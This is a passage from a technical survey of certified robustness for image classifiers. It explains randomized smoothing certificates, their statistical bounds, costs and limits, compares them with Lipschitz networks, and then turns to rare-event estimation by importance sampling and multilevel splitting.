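2. Run f on a large number n of new noisy copies, often 100,000, and count the votes for the guessed class. Use the count to calculate a lower bound on p_A that is correct with probability at least 1 − δ.
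3. If the lower bound is above one half, return the class and the radius σΦ⁻¹(lower bound). Otherwise, abstain.

The second sample has to be new because reusing the first would overestimate the probability of a class that won it by chance. A wrong guess usually leads only to an abstention, because the lower bound for a class without a true majority exceeds one half with probability at most δ.

The lower bound comes from the Clopper–Pearson method, which uses the exact binomial distribution. For n = 100,000, δ = 0.001 and σ = 0.5, if all the votes agree, the bound is 0.001^(1/100,000), or about 0.99993, by the same calculation as in a zero-failure test. Since Φ⁻¹(0.99993) is about 3.81, the radius is 1.91. If only 99,000 votes agree, the bound is about 0.989 and the radius is about 1.145, which is 40% smaller.

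Certifying a large radius requires a large sample, even when the vote is unanimous. For a radius of 4σ, the lower bound on p_A must reach 0.999968, which takes about 218,000 unanimous votes. Cohen and colleagues put the number of votes at roughly 10^5. A radius of 5σ would take about 24 million. In practice, developers obtain larger radii by increasing σ, but then f has to recognize noisier images.

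Reducing the error chance δ is much easier. *LipNeXt*, which presents a rival method with deterministic guarantees, argues that even a false-certificate rate below 0.1% is too high for security-critical uses, and that reducing it requires significantly more samples. But lowering δ from one in a thousand to one in a million only doubles the number of unanimous votes needed for a given radius. With the number of votes fixed at 100,000, the same change reduces the largest possible radius from 3.81σ to 3.64σ.

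### What one certificate covers

Suppose that CERTIFY returns "ambulance" with a radius of 1.0 for a photograph. The guarantee is that g answers "ambulance" for every altered version of the photograph within Euclidean distance 1.0. This holds regardless of how an attacker found the alteration or how rarely random noise would produce it, and it requires no assumption about which photographs occur in deployment. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, a radius of 1.0 allows a change of up to 255 brightness levels in one pixel value, or about 25 levels in each of 100 pixel values.

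The random sampling affects only whether the certificate is valid. With δ = 0.001, running the procedure on a thousand photographs produces at most one false certificate on average.

The guarantee covers g and not f. It also does not imply that "ambulance" is correct, since g can be consistently wrong.

A deployed system cannot calculate g exactly either. For predictions, Cohen and colleagues use a separate procedure that runs f on fewer copies and abstains when the vote is too close. On ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 classes, a prediction from 100 copies took 0.15 seconds. The procedure classified 65% of the images correctly and abstained on 12%. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%.

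An attacker can cause these abstentions with a perturbation smaller than the certified radius. Suppose that σ = 0.5 and that f answers correctly on 99% of the noisy copies, which gives a radius of 1.16. A perturbation of length 1.0 may reduce the correct share to 63%. With 100 copies and two classes, the procedure needs 67 votes for one class to keep its chance of error at or below 0.001, so it would abstain more than three times in four, though it would almost never return the wrong class. A developer who needs an answer every time has to run more copies or certify a smaller radius within which the correct class keeps a clear majority.

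### Certified accuracy is an average

Researchers compare smoothed classifiers by certified accuracy, the share of test images for which CERTIFY returns the correct class and a radius of at least r. Each certificate is a worst-case guarantee, but certified accuracy is distributional and applies only to new images from the same source as the test set.

A user can run CERTIFY on a new photograph from any source to learn whether the answer of g is stable. But the user does not know the correct label, and expects the stable answer to be correct because of results on the test set. Those results may not hold for photographs of a different kind.

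The published shares also have two sources of statistical error. First, some certificates may be false, but the correction that Cohen and colleagues derive for this is small. If 49% of 500 images receive certificates with δ = 0.001, the true share for those images is at least 48.2% with 99% confidence. Second, the 500 images are only a sample of ImageNet, which introduces a larger error. As an estimate for all of ImageNet, 49% has a 95% margin of error of about 4.4 percentage points.

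Researchers often certify only a small sample of test images because certification is slow. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds per image with 100,000 noisy copies. *RRISE* (2026) reports that certifying all 50,000 validation images with that many copies of each takes over 1,500 hours on a graphics processor.

### The first ImageNet results

Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of 500 ImageNet images at radius 0.5 and 12% at radius 3.0. At the time, no other kind of certified defence had worked on full-size ImageNet photographs.

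These two figures come from different classifiers. With σ = 0.25, the smoothed classifier was correct on 67% of unaltered images, but it could not certify any radius above 0.95, because even a unanimous vote certifies a radius of only 3.81σ. With σ = 1.0, it certified some radii above 3.0, but accuracy on unaltered images fell to 44% and certified accuracy at radius 0.5 fell to 38%. Papers usually report the best σ separately for each radius, so a row of published results may not describe any single classifier.

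The base classifier has to recognize images under heavy noise, which ordinary training does not prepare it for, so Cohen and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the training images. Later methods trained more directly for a stable vote. SmoothAdv trains the base classifier on adversarial examples found by attacking the smoothed classifier, MACER maximizes the certified radius itself, and Consistency rewards similar answers on different noisy copies. *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2024) lists results in which SmoothAdv raised certified accuracy on ImageNet from 49% to 56% at radius 0.5, and from 19% to 28% at radius 2.0.

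Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) showed in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* that existing training methods consistently increase the average radius while reducing robustness on hard images. Very large radii on easy images can raise the average. For example, a classifier that gives every image the same label never changes its answer, so its radius is unlimited on the images for which that label is correct. Sun, Mao and colleagues also reached a record average on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, with strategies such as discarding the hard training images. Certified accuracy at several radii is a better basis for comparison because it shows the radii at which a method gains or loses accuracy.

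### Removing the noise before classification

Larger gains came from changing the base classifier, f. The theorem assumes nothing about f, so it still holds when f is a denoiser followed by an ordinary classifier. The denoiser removes most of the noise from each copy, so the classifier receives images similar to the clean photographs it was trained on.

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, used a diffusion model as the denoiser. Diffusion models generate images by starting from pure noise and removing it in many small steps. Carlini and colleagues pick the step whose noise level matches σ, use the model to estimate the noise in the image, and subtract the estimate in a single pass. This is faster than taking many steps and avoids accumulating their errors. Without retraining the diffusion model or the classifier, they certified 71% of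 ImageNet images at radius 0.5, 14 percentage points above the previous best.

The denoised image equals the clean image plus σ times the error in the estimated noise. When σ is large, this error can turn the result into a sharp image of the wrong object. It can also leave subtle differences from real photographs that confuse the classifier. Recent work tries to make the classifier handle both problems.

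Jang and colleagues fine-tune the classifier only on denoised images that still show the right object, as judged by the classifier itself. They add adversarial training for photographs whose denoised copies all pass this check. On ImageNet, they updated 0.9 million parameters, about 1% of the classifier. Certified accuracy at radius 2.0 was 39.4%, compared with 29.5% for the method of Carlini and colleagues, which used a classifier more than three times as large.

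In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) adjust the noise for each training image so that the denoised result misleads the classifier as much as possible, and then train the classifier on that result. They report certified accuracies of 74% at radius 0.5 and 29% at radius 3.0, compared with 68% and 22% in their own run of diffusion denoising with ordinary fine-tuning.

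The table shows certified accuracy on ImageNet in per cent. The rows for Cohen and colleagues and those from 2022 onwards use δ = 0.001. Each figure uses the best σ for its radius, except in the last row. The SmoothAdv and diffusion figures are those listed by Jang and colleagues.

| Method | Votes per image | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training with noise, Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | 100,000 | 49 | 37 | 29 | 19 | 15 | 12 |
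| SmoothAdv, 2019 | 100,000 | 56 | 45 | 38 | 28 | 26 | – |
| Diffusion denoiser, Carlini and colleagues, 2022 | 10,000 | 71.1 | 54.3 | 38.1 | 29.5 | – | – |
| Selective fine-tuning, Jang and colleagues, 2024 | 10,000 | 71.9 | 60.1 | 45.8 | 39.4 | 30.7 | – |
| Fine-tuning on the hardest noise, Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2025 | 10,000 | 74 | 64 | 56 | 40 | 38 | 29 |
| Noise level chosen for each image, 2025 | 10,000 | 60.6 | 48.0 | 33.6 | 17.0 | – | – |

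The highest figures are also the least precise. Hedayatnia and colleagues tested only 100 ImageNet images, so their 74% has a margin of error of about nine points, while Jang and colleagues tested 1,000, for a margin of about three. The two methods are nearly tied at radii 0.5 and 2.0, and the apparent ten-point lead at radius 1.5 needs confirmation from a larger test.

Baselines vary too. Published certified accuracies for diffusion denoising without fine-tuning include 71.1%, 64.4% and 62% at radius 0.5. The comparisons reporting the lower two did not use σ = 0.25, the noise level best suited to small radii, and the classifiers and test images also differed.

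However, the progress since 2019 is too large to be an artefact of these differences. The later results also used a tenth as many votes per image, which makes large radii harder to certify. With σ = 1.0 and 10,000 votes, a radius of 3.0 can be certified only if at most three votes dissent. Hedayatnia and colleagues reached this radius on 29 of their 100 images.

### Choosing the noise for each image

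The best σ differs from image to image, but choosing it separately for each image can invalidate the certificate. The proof compares noisy copies of the original and altered images and requires the same σ for both, so it fails if an attacker can change σ by altering the image.

*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) solves the problem by smoothing twice. One smoothed classifier chooses the noise level σ from a short list, and another uses that σ to classify the image. Each has its own certified radius. The combined prediction is certified within the smaller radius, because neither σ nor the label can change there. The two certificates split the permitted probability of error equally. Sun, Mao and Vechev also formalized their proofs in the proof-checking language Lean.

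On CIFAR-10, certification took 22.6 seconds per image instead of 14.1, and the method certified more images than the best previous variable-noise method at most radii. The benefit on ImageNet is less clear. An unmodified diffusion denoiser with σ fixed at 0.5 certified 64.4%, 52.4% and 34.8% of images at radii 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5, slightly more than the variable-noise system at each radius. A fixed σ of 0.5 cannot reach radius 2.0 with 10,000 votes, but fixing σ at 1.0 certified 24.0% of images there, compared with 17.0% for the variable-noise system.

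*Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) starts from pure noise and repeatedly uses the original image to guide denoising over many steps. A running budget limits the total information the steps may use, so the usual formula for the radius still holds. The method helps only under heavy noise. On 250 ImageNet images with σ = 1.5, its best version returned a correct answer with a positive radius for 46.8%, compared with 38.4% for one-step denoising. With σ = 1.0, one-step denoising was slightly ahead, at 62.0% to 61.2%.

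### Other shapes of noise and other kinds of output

The strength of the noise can vary across coordinates. In *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization*, Hong, Kundu and colleagues (2025) add more noise to some pixels than to others and report improvements in certified accuracy of up to 182.6%. The guaranteed region is then shaped like an ellipsoid. It allows larger changes to the pixels with more noise, but the size of the largest ball that fits inside it depends on the pixel with the least noise. The improvement is therefore not directly comparable with the figures for Euclidean radii in the table.

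A similar caution applies to *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026), which reports 84.3% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.5 and 76.1% at 3.0. It measures a perturbation by the sum of the absolute changes to all coordinates, which is never smaller than the Euclidean length, so a ball of a given radius contains fewer perturbations than a Euclidean ball of the same radius. The method is also nearly ten times as fast as ordinary smoothing because it replaces much of the sampling with a calculation on a locally linear approximation of the network. Any error in that approximation adds uncertainty that the binomial bound does not cover.

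Smoothing can also apply to systems that write text, if another program sorts their answers into classes. In *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025) study models that answer a written question about an image. They add noise only to the image and have a second language model classify each answer as harmful or harmless. If most answers are harmless, the usual formula gives a radius within which no change to the image can reverse the majority. The certificate does not cover changes to the question.

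Running such a model 100,000 times per image is rarely practical. Seferis and colleagues calculate that a hundredth or a thousandth of the usual number of samples is enough, with little loss of radius. The loss is larger when the vote is more one-sided. Cutting the sample from 100,000 to 1,000 shortens the radius by about 12% if 90% of the answers agree, and by about a third, from 3.81σ to 2.46σ, if all of them agree.

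They also prove that the certificate remains valid when the judge makes mistakes, provided that its error rate is below one half and it is equally likely to err in either direction. The second condition matters in practice. Suppose that 60% of the answers are harmful, and that the judge passes 40% of these as harmless but never makes the opposite mistake. It then labels 64% of all answers harmless, and the procedure certifies that most answers are harmless when most are harmful. The theorem still holds for the judge's labels, because the model and the judge together form the base classifier, but the certificate's usefulness depends on how accurate those labels are.

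## What limits smoothing certificates: dimension, cost and meaning

The certified radius of a smoothed classifier, σΦ⁻¹(p_A), does not depend on the input dimension d. But as d grows, a given radius protects against smaller changes per pixel, because small changes to every pixel add up to a larger Euclidean distance.

Changing each of d coordinates by an amount t makes a perturbation of Euclidean length t√d. A certificate of radius R therefore covers changing every coordinate by the same amount only if that amount is at most R/√d. For a photograph with 150,528 coordinates and a radius of 1.0, the limit is 1/388 per coordinate, or about 0.66 of one grey level on a scale of 255. The certificate does not cover a one-level change to every coordinate, which has length 1.52, but it does cover one-level changes to about 65,000 coordinates, or 43% of them. Attacks on ImageNet classifiers are often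 allowed to change each coordinate by up to four levels. Covering such attacks would take a radius of 6.1, about twice the largest radius at which smoothing papers usually report results.

### Why other noise does not help

Gaussian noise suits Euclidean length, so a different noise might seem better against an attacker who changes every pixel a little. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, proved that the gain is small at best. They measure a perturbation v by its ℓq norm, (Σ|vᵢ|^q)^(1/q), which is the Euclidean length when q = 2 and approaches the largest single change as q grows. For q above 2, the largest radius that the votes can guarantee shrinks with dimension in proportion to

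d^(1/q − 1/2).

For the ℓ∞ norm, this is 1/√d. The result holds for any symmetric, continuous noise that is independent and identically distributed across coordinates.

The proof uses a base classifier that adds up all the coordinates and compares the total with a threshold. Independent noise partly cancels in the sum, so the total has a standard deviation of only σ√d. An attacker who adds t to every coordinate shifts the total by td, so a t of only a few times σ/√d is enough to overcome the noise. The shape of the noise hardly matters, because the variance of a sum of independent terms depends only on their variances.

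With two classes and 99% of the votes, Gaussian noise certifies an ℓ∞ radius of 2.33σ/√d, and no other noise of this kind can certify more than 7.07σ/√d. Some noise certifies far less. If the noise is uniform between −b and b, the ℓ∞ radius is below 2b/d, which is 0.003 of a grey level for σ = 0.5 and a 150,528-coordinate photograph. Kumar and colleagues also found that, on CIFAR-10, the shape of the noise had almost no effect on the accuracy of base classifiers once σ was fixed.

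### Do larger images tolerate more noise?

Cohen and colleagues anticipated the objection that a fixed Euclidean radius is a weaker guarantee on a larger image. They argued that larger images remain recognizable under heavier noise, so a developer can raise σ to obtain larger radii.

For example, suppose a classifier works on images of 56 by 56 pixels with noise of standard deviation σ, and the same scenes are also available at 224 by 224. A new base classifier can average each block of 4 by 4 pixels and pass the result to the old one. Averaging 16 independent noise values divides their standard deviation by four, so the new classifier can use noise of 4σ and get the same votes. Its certified radius is then four times as large. But the same visible alteration covers 16 times as many coordinates at the higher resolution, so its L2 norm is also four times as large, and the protection against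 it is unchanged.

Higher resolution alone therefore does not weaken smoothing certificates, but this argument depends on neighbouring pixels carrying much the same information. It does not apply to, for example, an input of 150,528 unrelated measurements.

Results on real images are less favourable. An ImageNet photograph has 49 times as many coordinates as a CIFAR-10 image, so it needs seven times the radius for the same protection per coordinate. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* reports that ordinary smoothing certified 41.4% of CIFAR-10 images at radius 0.5. The equivalent radius on ImageNet is 3.5, and Cohen and colleagues certified only 12% of images there at the smaller radius of 3.0. Part of the gap comes from the task rather than the number of pixels, since many of ImageNet's classes differ in fine details that heavy noise destroys. Even so, developers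 have not been able to raise σ enough to keep the same protection per coordinate on larger images.

Some papers describe a curse of dimensionality for Euclidean radii too. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Xia, Yu and colleagues, 2024) starts from a bound by Wu and colleagues (2021) that multiplies 5/√d by roughly the typical length of the noise. For Gaussian noise that length is σ√d, so the bound is about 5σ in every dimension. It shrinks as the dimension grows only if σ shrinks too, and Xia and colleagues set σ to 1/√d in the plot they use to illustrate the problem.

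### Using more than the vote

Xia and colleagues' dual smoothing splits each image into two interleaved half-size images, smooths each with its own classifier, and adds the vote shares. (An unrelated method, also called "dual" smoothing, chooses a noise level for each image.) If both halves give the correct class a share p_A, the certified radius is √2·σΦ⁻¹(p_A), about 41% larger than ordinary smoothing gives for the same share. Xia and colleagues report substantial improvements on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

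However, each classifier sees only half the pixels, so its vote may be less decisive. For a classifier that adds up evidence spread evenly over the image, this loss exactly cancels the gain. The method helps when half an image is nearly as recognizable as the whole, but even then the gain is only a constant factor and the dependence on d doesn't change.

A more fundamental remedy is to learn something about the base classifier besides its vote share. The usual radius allows for the worst case, in which all the errors lie beyond a flat boundary. They could instead lie only among noisy copies that are unusually far from the image, which would be much less dangerous. *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (Kumari, Bhardwaj and Jindal, 2023) reviews double sampling, which distinguishes these cases by taking a second vote under a truncated noise distribution. Its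 inventors proved that it can certify Euclidean radii that grow like √d, which would keep the protection per pixel constant. This requires a base classifier whose errors are arranged this favourably, and the second vote adds computation. Kumari and colleagues object that methods using the classifier's gradients also add computation to an already demanding procedure, and that their gains are limited.

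Another approach uses knowledge of which inputs are possible, for instance by discarding noisy copies that look invalid or that the base classifier can't classify clearly. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) shows that this can invalidate the certificate without warning. Suppose a filter discards nine out of ten copies, and 90% of the remaining copies are classified as A and 10% as B. Putting 0.9 into the usual formula gives a radius of 1.28σ. But the theorem uses the share of all copies that are both kept and classified as A, which is only 0.09, and the corresponding share for B, which is 0.01. These shares give a valid radius of 0.49σ.

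The usual formula fails because moving the image also changes how many noisy copies pass the filter. In a one-dimensional example with σ = 1, the filter keeps only values below −1, which count toward one class, and values above 1, which count toward the other. At an input of −0.1, 57.6% of the kept values count toward the first class, so the usual formula gives a radius of 0.19, but the predicted class changes at 0, only 0.1 away. The corrected formula gives exactly 0.1. Khilji and colleagues also found label changes inside the radii calculated for AuditVotes, a released system with a confidence filter.

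Filtering is safe when the set of accepted inputs is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. The set of images with every brightness between 0 and 1 is convex, but filtering with it rejects almost every noisy copy in high dimensions. With σ = 0.25, each of a copy's 150,528 coordinates has at least a 4.5% chance of leaving the range. A developer can instead clip the values that fall outside. Clipping counts as part of the base classifier, so the ordinary certificate remains valid.

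### What certification costs

In 2019, Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify each ImageNet photograph, because they ran the base classifier about 100,000 times at roughly a millisecond per run. Faster hardware has not solved the problem, because base classifiers have also grown. The Laplace-bridged paper reports 123.5 seconds per photograph for a larger network on an A100, a much more powerful processor. The runs are independent, so a hundred processors could finish in about a second, but the total computation would be the same.

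Certification can take less time without weakening the guarantee, because many photographs need far fewer than 100,000 votes. A method Voracek published in 2024 uses confidence bounds that stay valid however often the program checks them, so the program can stop as soon as the radius is precise enough. In the same comparison, this cut the time to 24.9 seconds and lowered certified accuracy at radius 1.0 only slightly, from 34.6% to 34.2%.

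Laplace-bridged smoothing saves more by calculating what the votes would be. It runs the network once on the clean image and computes how small changes to the input affect the network's internal features. It then treats the network as linear, so Gaussian noise on the image becomes Gaussian noise on the class scores, with a spread it can calculate. Finally, it converts the scores into a simple distribution over class probabilities and draws its 100,000 samples from that distribution, without running the network again. This takes 10.8 seconds per ImageNet photograph. On a Raspberry Pi 4, a small hobbyist computer, it cut the time for a CIFAR-10 image from 691 seconds to 1.4.

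The linear approximation is accurate only for small changes, but noise with σ = 0.5 has a typical length of 194 on an ImageNet photograph. The paper's own results suggest that the approximation fails badly there. Its main experiments use networks trained without noise. When it applied ordinary smoothing to such networks on ImageNet, real votes certified the correct class for only 0.4% of photographs, even at radius zero, compared with the 67.0% reported for Laplace-bridged smoothing. If the method's lower bounds on the vote share were valid, 100,000 real votes should have confirmed nearly all the photographs it certified. Its certificates therefore seem to describe the linear approximation and not the smoothed classifier that a user would run.

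*RRISE* replaces the votes with a prediction too, but checks that prediction against real votes. A second network learns to predict vote shares from clean images. The developer then measures its errors on a calibration set and subtracts a safety margin from each prediction, large enough to cover most of those errors. Certifying a new image takes one run instead of up to 10,000, and certified accuracy stays within 0.84 percentage points of ordinary smoothing. Preparing the second network takes so much computation that the method saves computation overall only after about 100,000 images.

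The speedup changes the kind of guarantee. A vote-based certificate has the same small chance of error on every image. The guarantee in *RRISE* and the marginal guarantees for proxy certificates in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) hold on average over images from the same source as the calibration set. Attacked images do not come from that source. Even a correct certificate for a clean image covers only the smoothed classifier's answers on altered versions of that image, not those of the fast network that replaces the classifier. An attacker may therefore be able to fool the fast network inside the certified radius.

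### Networks that need no sampling

A network can also be built so that a certificate follows from its structure. A function has Lipschitz constant K if its output never changes by more than K times the length of the change to its input. If a two-class network decides by the sign of a score s with Lipschitz constant K, no perturbation shorter than |s|/K can bring the score to zero, so |s|/K is a certified radius. Computing it takes one run of the network and no random sampling, and the certificate applies to the network itself rather than to a smoothed version.

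It is hard to find a K small enough to be useful. Multiplying the constants of all the layers gives a valid K, but for an ordinary network it is usually so large that the radius is negligible. The network in *LipNeXt* consists of operations that each have a constant of 1. Its matrices are orthogonal, so they rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length. It mixes information between neighbouring parts of an image by shifting some features one position sideways, up or down. The paper proves that such shifts, with or without a change of sign, are the only single-channel convolutions with wrap-around edges that preserve all distances.

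Earlier Lipschitz networks mostly had fewer than a hundred million parameters on ImageNet, while *LipNeXt* reaches two billion. It certifies 22.4% of ImageNet photographs at radius 1.0, compared with 14.2% for an earlier Lipschitz network. Smoothing certifies far more at that radius. It reached 37% in 2019 and 54.3% in 2022 with a diffusion denoiser. At radius 0.14, a separately trained *LipNeXt* model certifies 41.2%, while smoothing without a denoiser certified 52.7% at the larger radius of 0.25.

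The results are closer on small images. With synthetic training images, *LipNeXt* certifies 68.6% of CIFAR-10 images at radius 0.28, against 51.8% at radius 0.25 for ordinary smoothing, though a denoiser would raise the smoothing figure. On ImageNet, doubling the network from one to two billion parameters added 1.3 percentage points at radius 1.0, so larger networks alone are unlikely to close the gap soon.

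The table compares results on ImageNet at radius 1.0. The first three rows come from the Laplace-bridged paper and use σ = 0.5.

| Method | Work per certificate | Certified accuracy | What could make a certificate false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing, fixed number of votes | 100,000 runs, 123.5 seconds | 34.6% | An unlucky sample |
| Smoothing, early stopping | Fewer runs, 24.9 seconds | 34.2% | An unlucky sample |
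| Laplace-bridged smoothing | One run plus derivatives, 10.8 seconds | 46.5% | A network that is not close to linear across the noise |
| *LipNeXt*, two billion parameters | One run | 22.4% | Rounding errors that make K exceed 1 |

Smoothing leads largely because it can use any base classifier, including large pretrained networks. A Lipschitz network has to be trained from scratch under strict constraints that reduce its accuracy. The *LipNeXt* model for radius 1.0 classifies only 41.0% of unaltered photographs correctly. A Lipschitz network is the better choice when a system must certify every input immediately and small radii are enough.

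### What a certificate means

These improvements do not address one objection to certification itself. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that a certificate bounds the distance to the nearest input with a different answer, but does not show that the answer is right or that the input has not been tampered with.

Their example is a random classifier that returns one fixed class with probability 0.75 for every input. Smoothing certifies every image with a radius of 0.67σ. If the images are spread evenly over ten classes, 90% of these certificates are for wrong answers.

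Attacked images can receive certificates too. Suppose an attacker alters a photograph of an ambulance until the smoothed classifier labels it "truck", then continues further in the same direction. The altered photograph may now be well inside the region labelled "truck", and the system will certify that label. Cullen and colleagues conclude that only the absence of a certificate gives a user reliable information. They worry that the word "guarantee" will lead companies to neglect other defences, and that published radii will help attackers by showing them where not to search.

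Defenders of certification can reply that the guarantee was never meant to establish correctness, which Cohen and colleagues measure separately through certified accuracy. The constant classifier would have a certified accuracy of 10%, so nobody who checked that figure, as is usual, would mistake it for a good classifier.

A certificate on an unlabelled image is also more informative than Cullen and colleagues' conclusion suggests, provided that the user can limit the size of an attack. If the system certifies "truck" with radius 0.8, and no attacker could have altered the photograph by more than 0.5, then the smoothed classifier would also have answered "truck" for the original photograph, which is within 0.5 of the one received. The answer may still be wrong, but not because of an attack. Cullen and colleagues accept that the prediction stays constant under such a limit. Their warning about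 published radii matters less when the attacker has the network, since that attacker can run the certification procedure too.

The dispute therefore depends on whether anyone can justify a limit on the attack, which is often hard to do in Euclidean length. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel is barely visible, but if neighbouring pixels typically differ by 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, the shift is a perturbation of length 19, more than six times the largest radius in the usual ImageNet results. Cullen and colleagues note that such certificates are unlikely to cover rotations and shifts. A Euclidean limit is easier to defend when an attacker can alter only a few pixels, or can add only a weak signal to a sensor whose range is known.

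## Rare-event estimation: measuring failure rates too small to sample

A zero-failure test can show that a failure probability p is below some limit, but it cannot measure p. The direct method is to draw n inputs from the input distribution and divide the number of failures by n. The relative standard error of this estimate is √((1 − p)/(np)), or roughly one over the square root of the expected number of failures. A relative error of 10% therefore requires about a hundred failures, and so about 100/p draws. For p = 10^−5 this is ten million runs of the network, as Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) point out in *SCARCE*. A network with p = 3 × 10^−8 would still fail about 30 times in a billion uses, but measuring p to the same precision would take more than three billion runs.

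Two older techniques from physics and engineering need far fewer runs. Importance sampling draws inputs from a distribution in which failures are common, and splitting approaches the failures in stages.

### Importance sampling

Let h(x) be the density of the input distribution. The tester draws n inputs from another density q(x), called the proposal, which favours inputs that are likely to fail. Each failure then counts as its weight w(x) = h(x)/q(x), the density ratio between the two distributions, and the estimate is

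p̂ = (1/n) · (sum of w(xᵢ) over the draws with s(xᵢ) ≥ 0).

A failing input that is a thousand times more likely under the proposal than under the original distribution gets a weight of 1/1000. This weight cancels the oversampling, so the estimate is unbiased (correct on average) for any proposal that can produce every failing input.

In the earlier example, the network fails once in a million draws, when Gaussian noise in one particular direction exceeds 4.75 standard deviations. If the tester moves the centre of the noise by 4.75 standard deviations in that direction, the network fails on half of the draws. Estimating the original failure rate with an error of 10% then takes about 540 draws instead of 100 million. The number of input dimensions doesn't affect this result, because the proposal differs from the input distribution in only one direction.

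The ideal proposal would produce only failing inputs, in proportion to h. Every weight would then equal p, so a single draw would give the exact answer. However, the formula for this proposal contains p, the number the tester is trying to find, as Renganathan and Booth (2026) explain in *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation*. They also warn that a poor proposal can give a larger variance than plain sampling.

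Testers often fit a proposal to failures from earlier draws, but in high dimensions small errors in the fit multiply across coordinates. If the fitted noise is 10% too wide in every coordinate, the mean squared weight, which determines how many draws are necessary, rises by a factor of only 1.015 per coordinate. Over 100 coordinates the factor is 4.6, but over the 784 pixels of a handwritten digit it is about 160,000, and over the 3,072 coordinates of a small colour photograph it is above 10^20. For the photograph, a typical weight is about 10^−13, although the average weight has to be 1. Nearly all the weight belongs to draws so rare that no feasible sample contains one, so the estimate is usually far too low. Webb and colleagues rejected importance sampling for neural networks because it scales poorly with dimension.

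A proposal can also miss an entire failure region. Suppose that the network in the earlier example also fails when the noise exceeds 4.75 standard deviations in the opposite direction, so p is two in a million, but the tester shifts the noise only one way. About one draw in 10^21 lands in the neglected region, and that draw has an enormous weight, which in theory makes the variance far larger than that of plain sampling. Cérou and Guyader (2014) mention this kind of dramatic failure in *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting*. In practice the draw never occurs, and the estimate settles at half the true value with a small apparent error.

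Bai, Huang and colleagues (2021) argue in *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* that variance is therefore too strict a criterion. Leaving out a failure region barely changes the estimate if that region is much less likely than the one the proposal covers. They prove that, for a broad class of problems, covering only the most likely failure points is enough as failures become rarer, provided the sample does not grow too fast. This helps when a network has too many failure regions to list, but the tester still has to find the most likely ones.

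Finding every failure region can be difficult even in two dimensions. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) describes a problem with three failure regions in which a standard adaptive method misses the third and returns a biased estimate. Helal and Elvira (2025), in *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability*, trace a similar weakness in an earlier method to its update rule, which recentres a single proposal on the best sample so far, so the method can converge on one region and miss the others. Their method adapts several proposals at once.

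### Adaptive multilevel splitting

Splitting avoids weights altogether. Physicists introduced it in the 1950s to study the transmission of particles, and Webb and colleagues adapted a later version to neural networks. It uses a series of rising score levels, L₁ < L₂ < … < 0, to break one small probability into several moderate ones:

p = P(s ≥ L₁) × P(s ≥ L₂ given s ≥ L₁) × … × P(s ≥ 0 given s ≥ the last level below 0).

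The adaptive version chooses the levels as it runs:

1. Draw N inputs from the input distribution and compute their scores.
2. Find the level that the worst-scoring tenth of the inputs reach, meaning the tenth closest to a violation. If this level is at or above 0, record the share of inputs that violate the property and stop.
3. Discard the inputs below the level, and copy the survivors at random until there are N inputs again.
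4. Give each copy M small random moves, rejecting any move that would take its score below the level.
5. Return to step 2.

The estimate is the product of the shares, 0.1 for each completed stage and the recorded share for the last.

Without step 4, the sample would soon consist of duplicates of a few inputs. The moves form a Markov chain, a random sequence in which each step depends only on the current position. When some inputs are more likely than others, the Metropolis–Hastings rule also rejects some moves towards less likely inputs. After enough moves, the copies are distributed like fresh draws from the inputs above the level.

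Suppose that p = 3 × 10^−8, N = 10,000 and M = 1,000. Seven stages each contribute a factor of 0.1. At the eighth stage, about 3,000 of the 10,000 copies violate the property, so the estimate is 0.1^7 × 0.3 = 3 × 10^−8. The seven rounds of moves take 7 × 10,000 × 1,000 = 7 × 10^7 runs of the network. Plain sampling would need about 3 × 10^9 runs for a relative error of 10%, almost fifty times as many.

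The precision is similar. With 10,000 independent inputs, a share of 0.1 has a relative error of 3%, and the product of the eight shares has an error of about 8%. Real copies are partly correlated, which increases the error. Cérou and Guyader proved that, when the sample is large, choosing the levels during the run gives the same error as fixing the best possible levels in advance.

Splitting's advantage grows quickly as failures become rarer. If p were a hundred million times smaller, splitting would need eight more stages and about twice as many runs, with a somewhat larger relative error, while plain sampling would need a hundred million times as many runs. With these settings, plain sampling needs fewer runs whenever p is above about two in a million, because splitting spends extra runs on its moves.

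If the network has no failures, the levels approach the highest possible score but never reach 0, so the algorithm would run forever. Webb and colleagues therefore stop it when the running estimate falls below a chosen threshold and report an estimate of zero.

### Tests on neural networks

Webb and colleagues first tested the method on the collision detector's 500 properties, which formal verifiers had already proved or disproved. With the settings in the worked example, splitting found counterexamples for all 172 properties that have them, including the 8 that plain sampling had missed, and returned zero for the other 328. A typical run took about 3 seconds, compared with 3 minutes for plain sampling.

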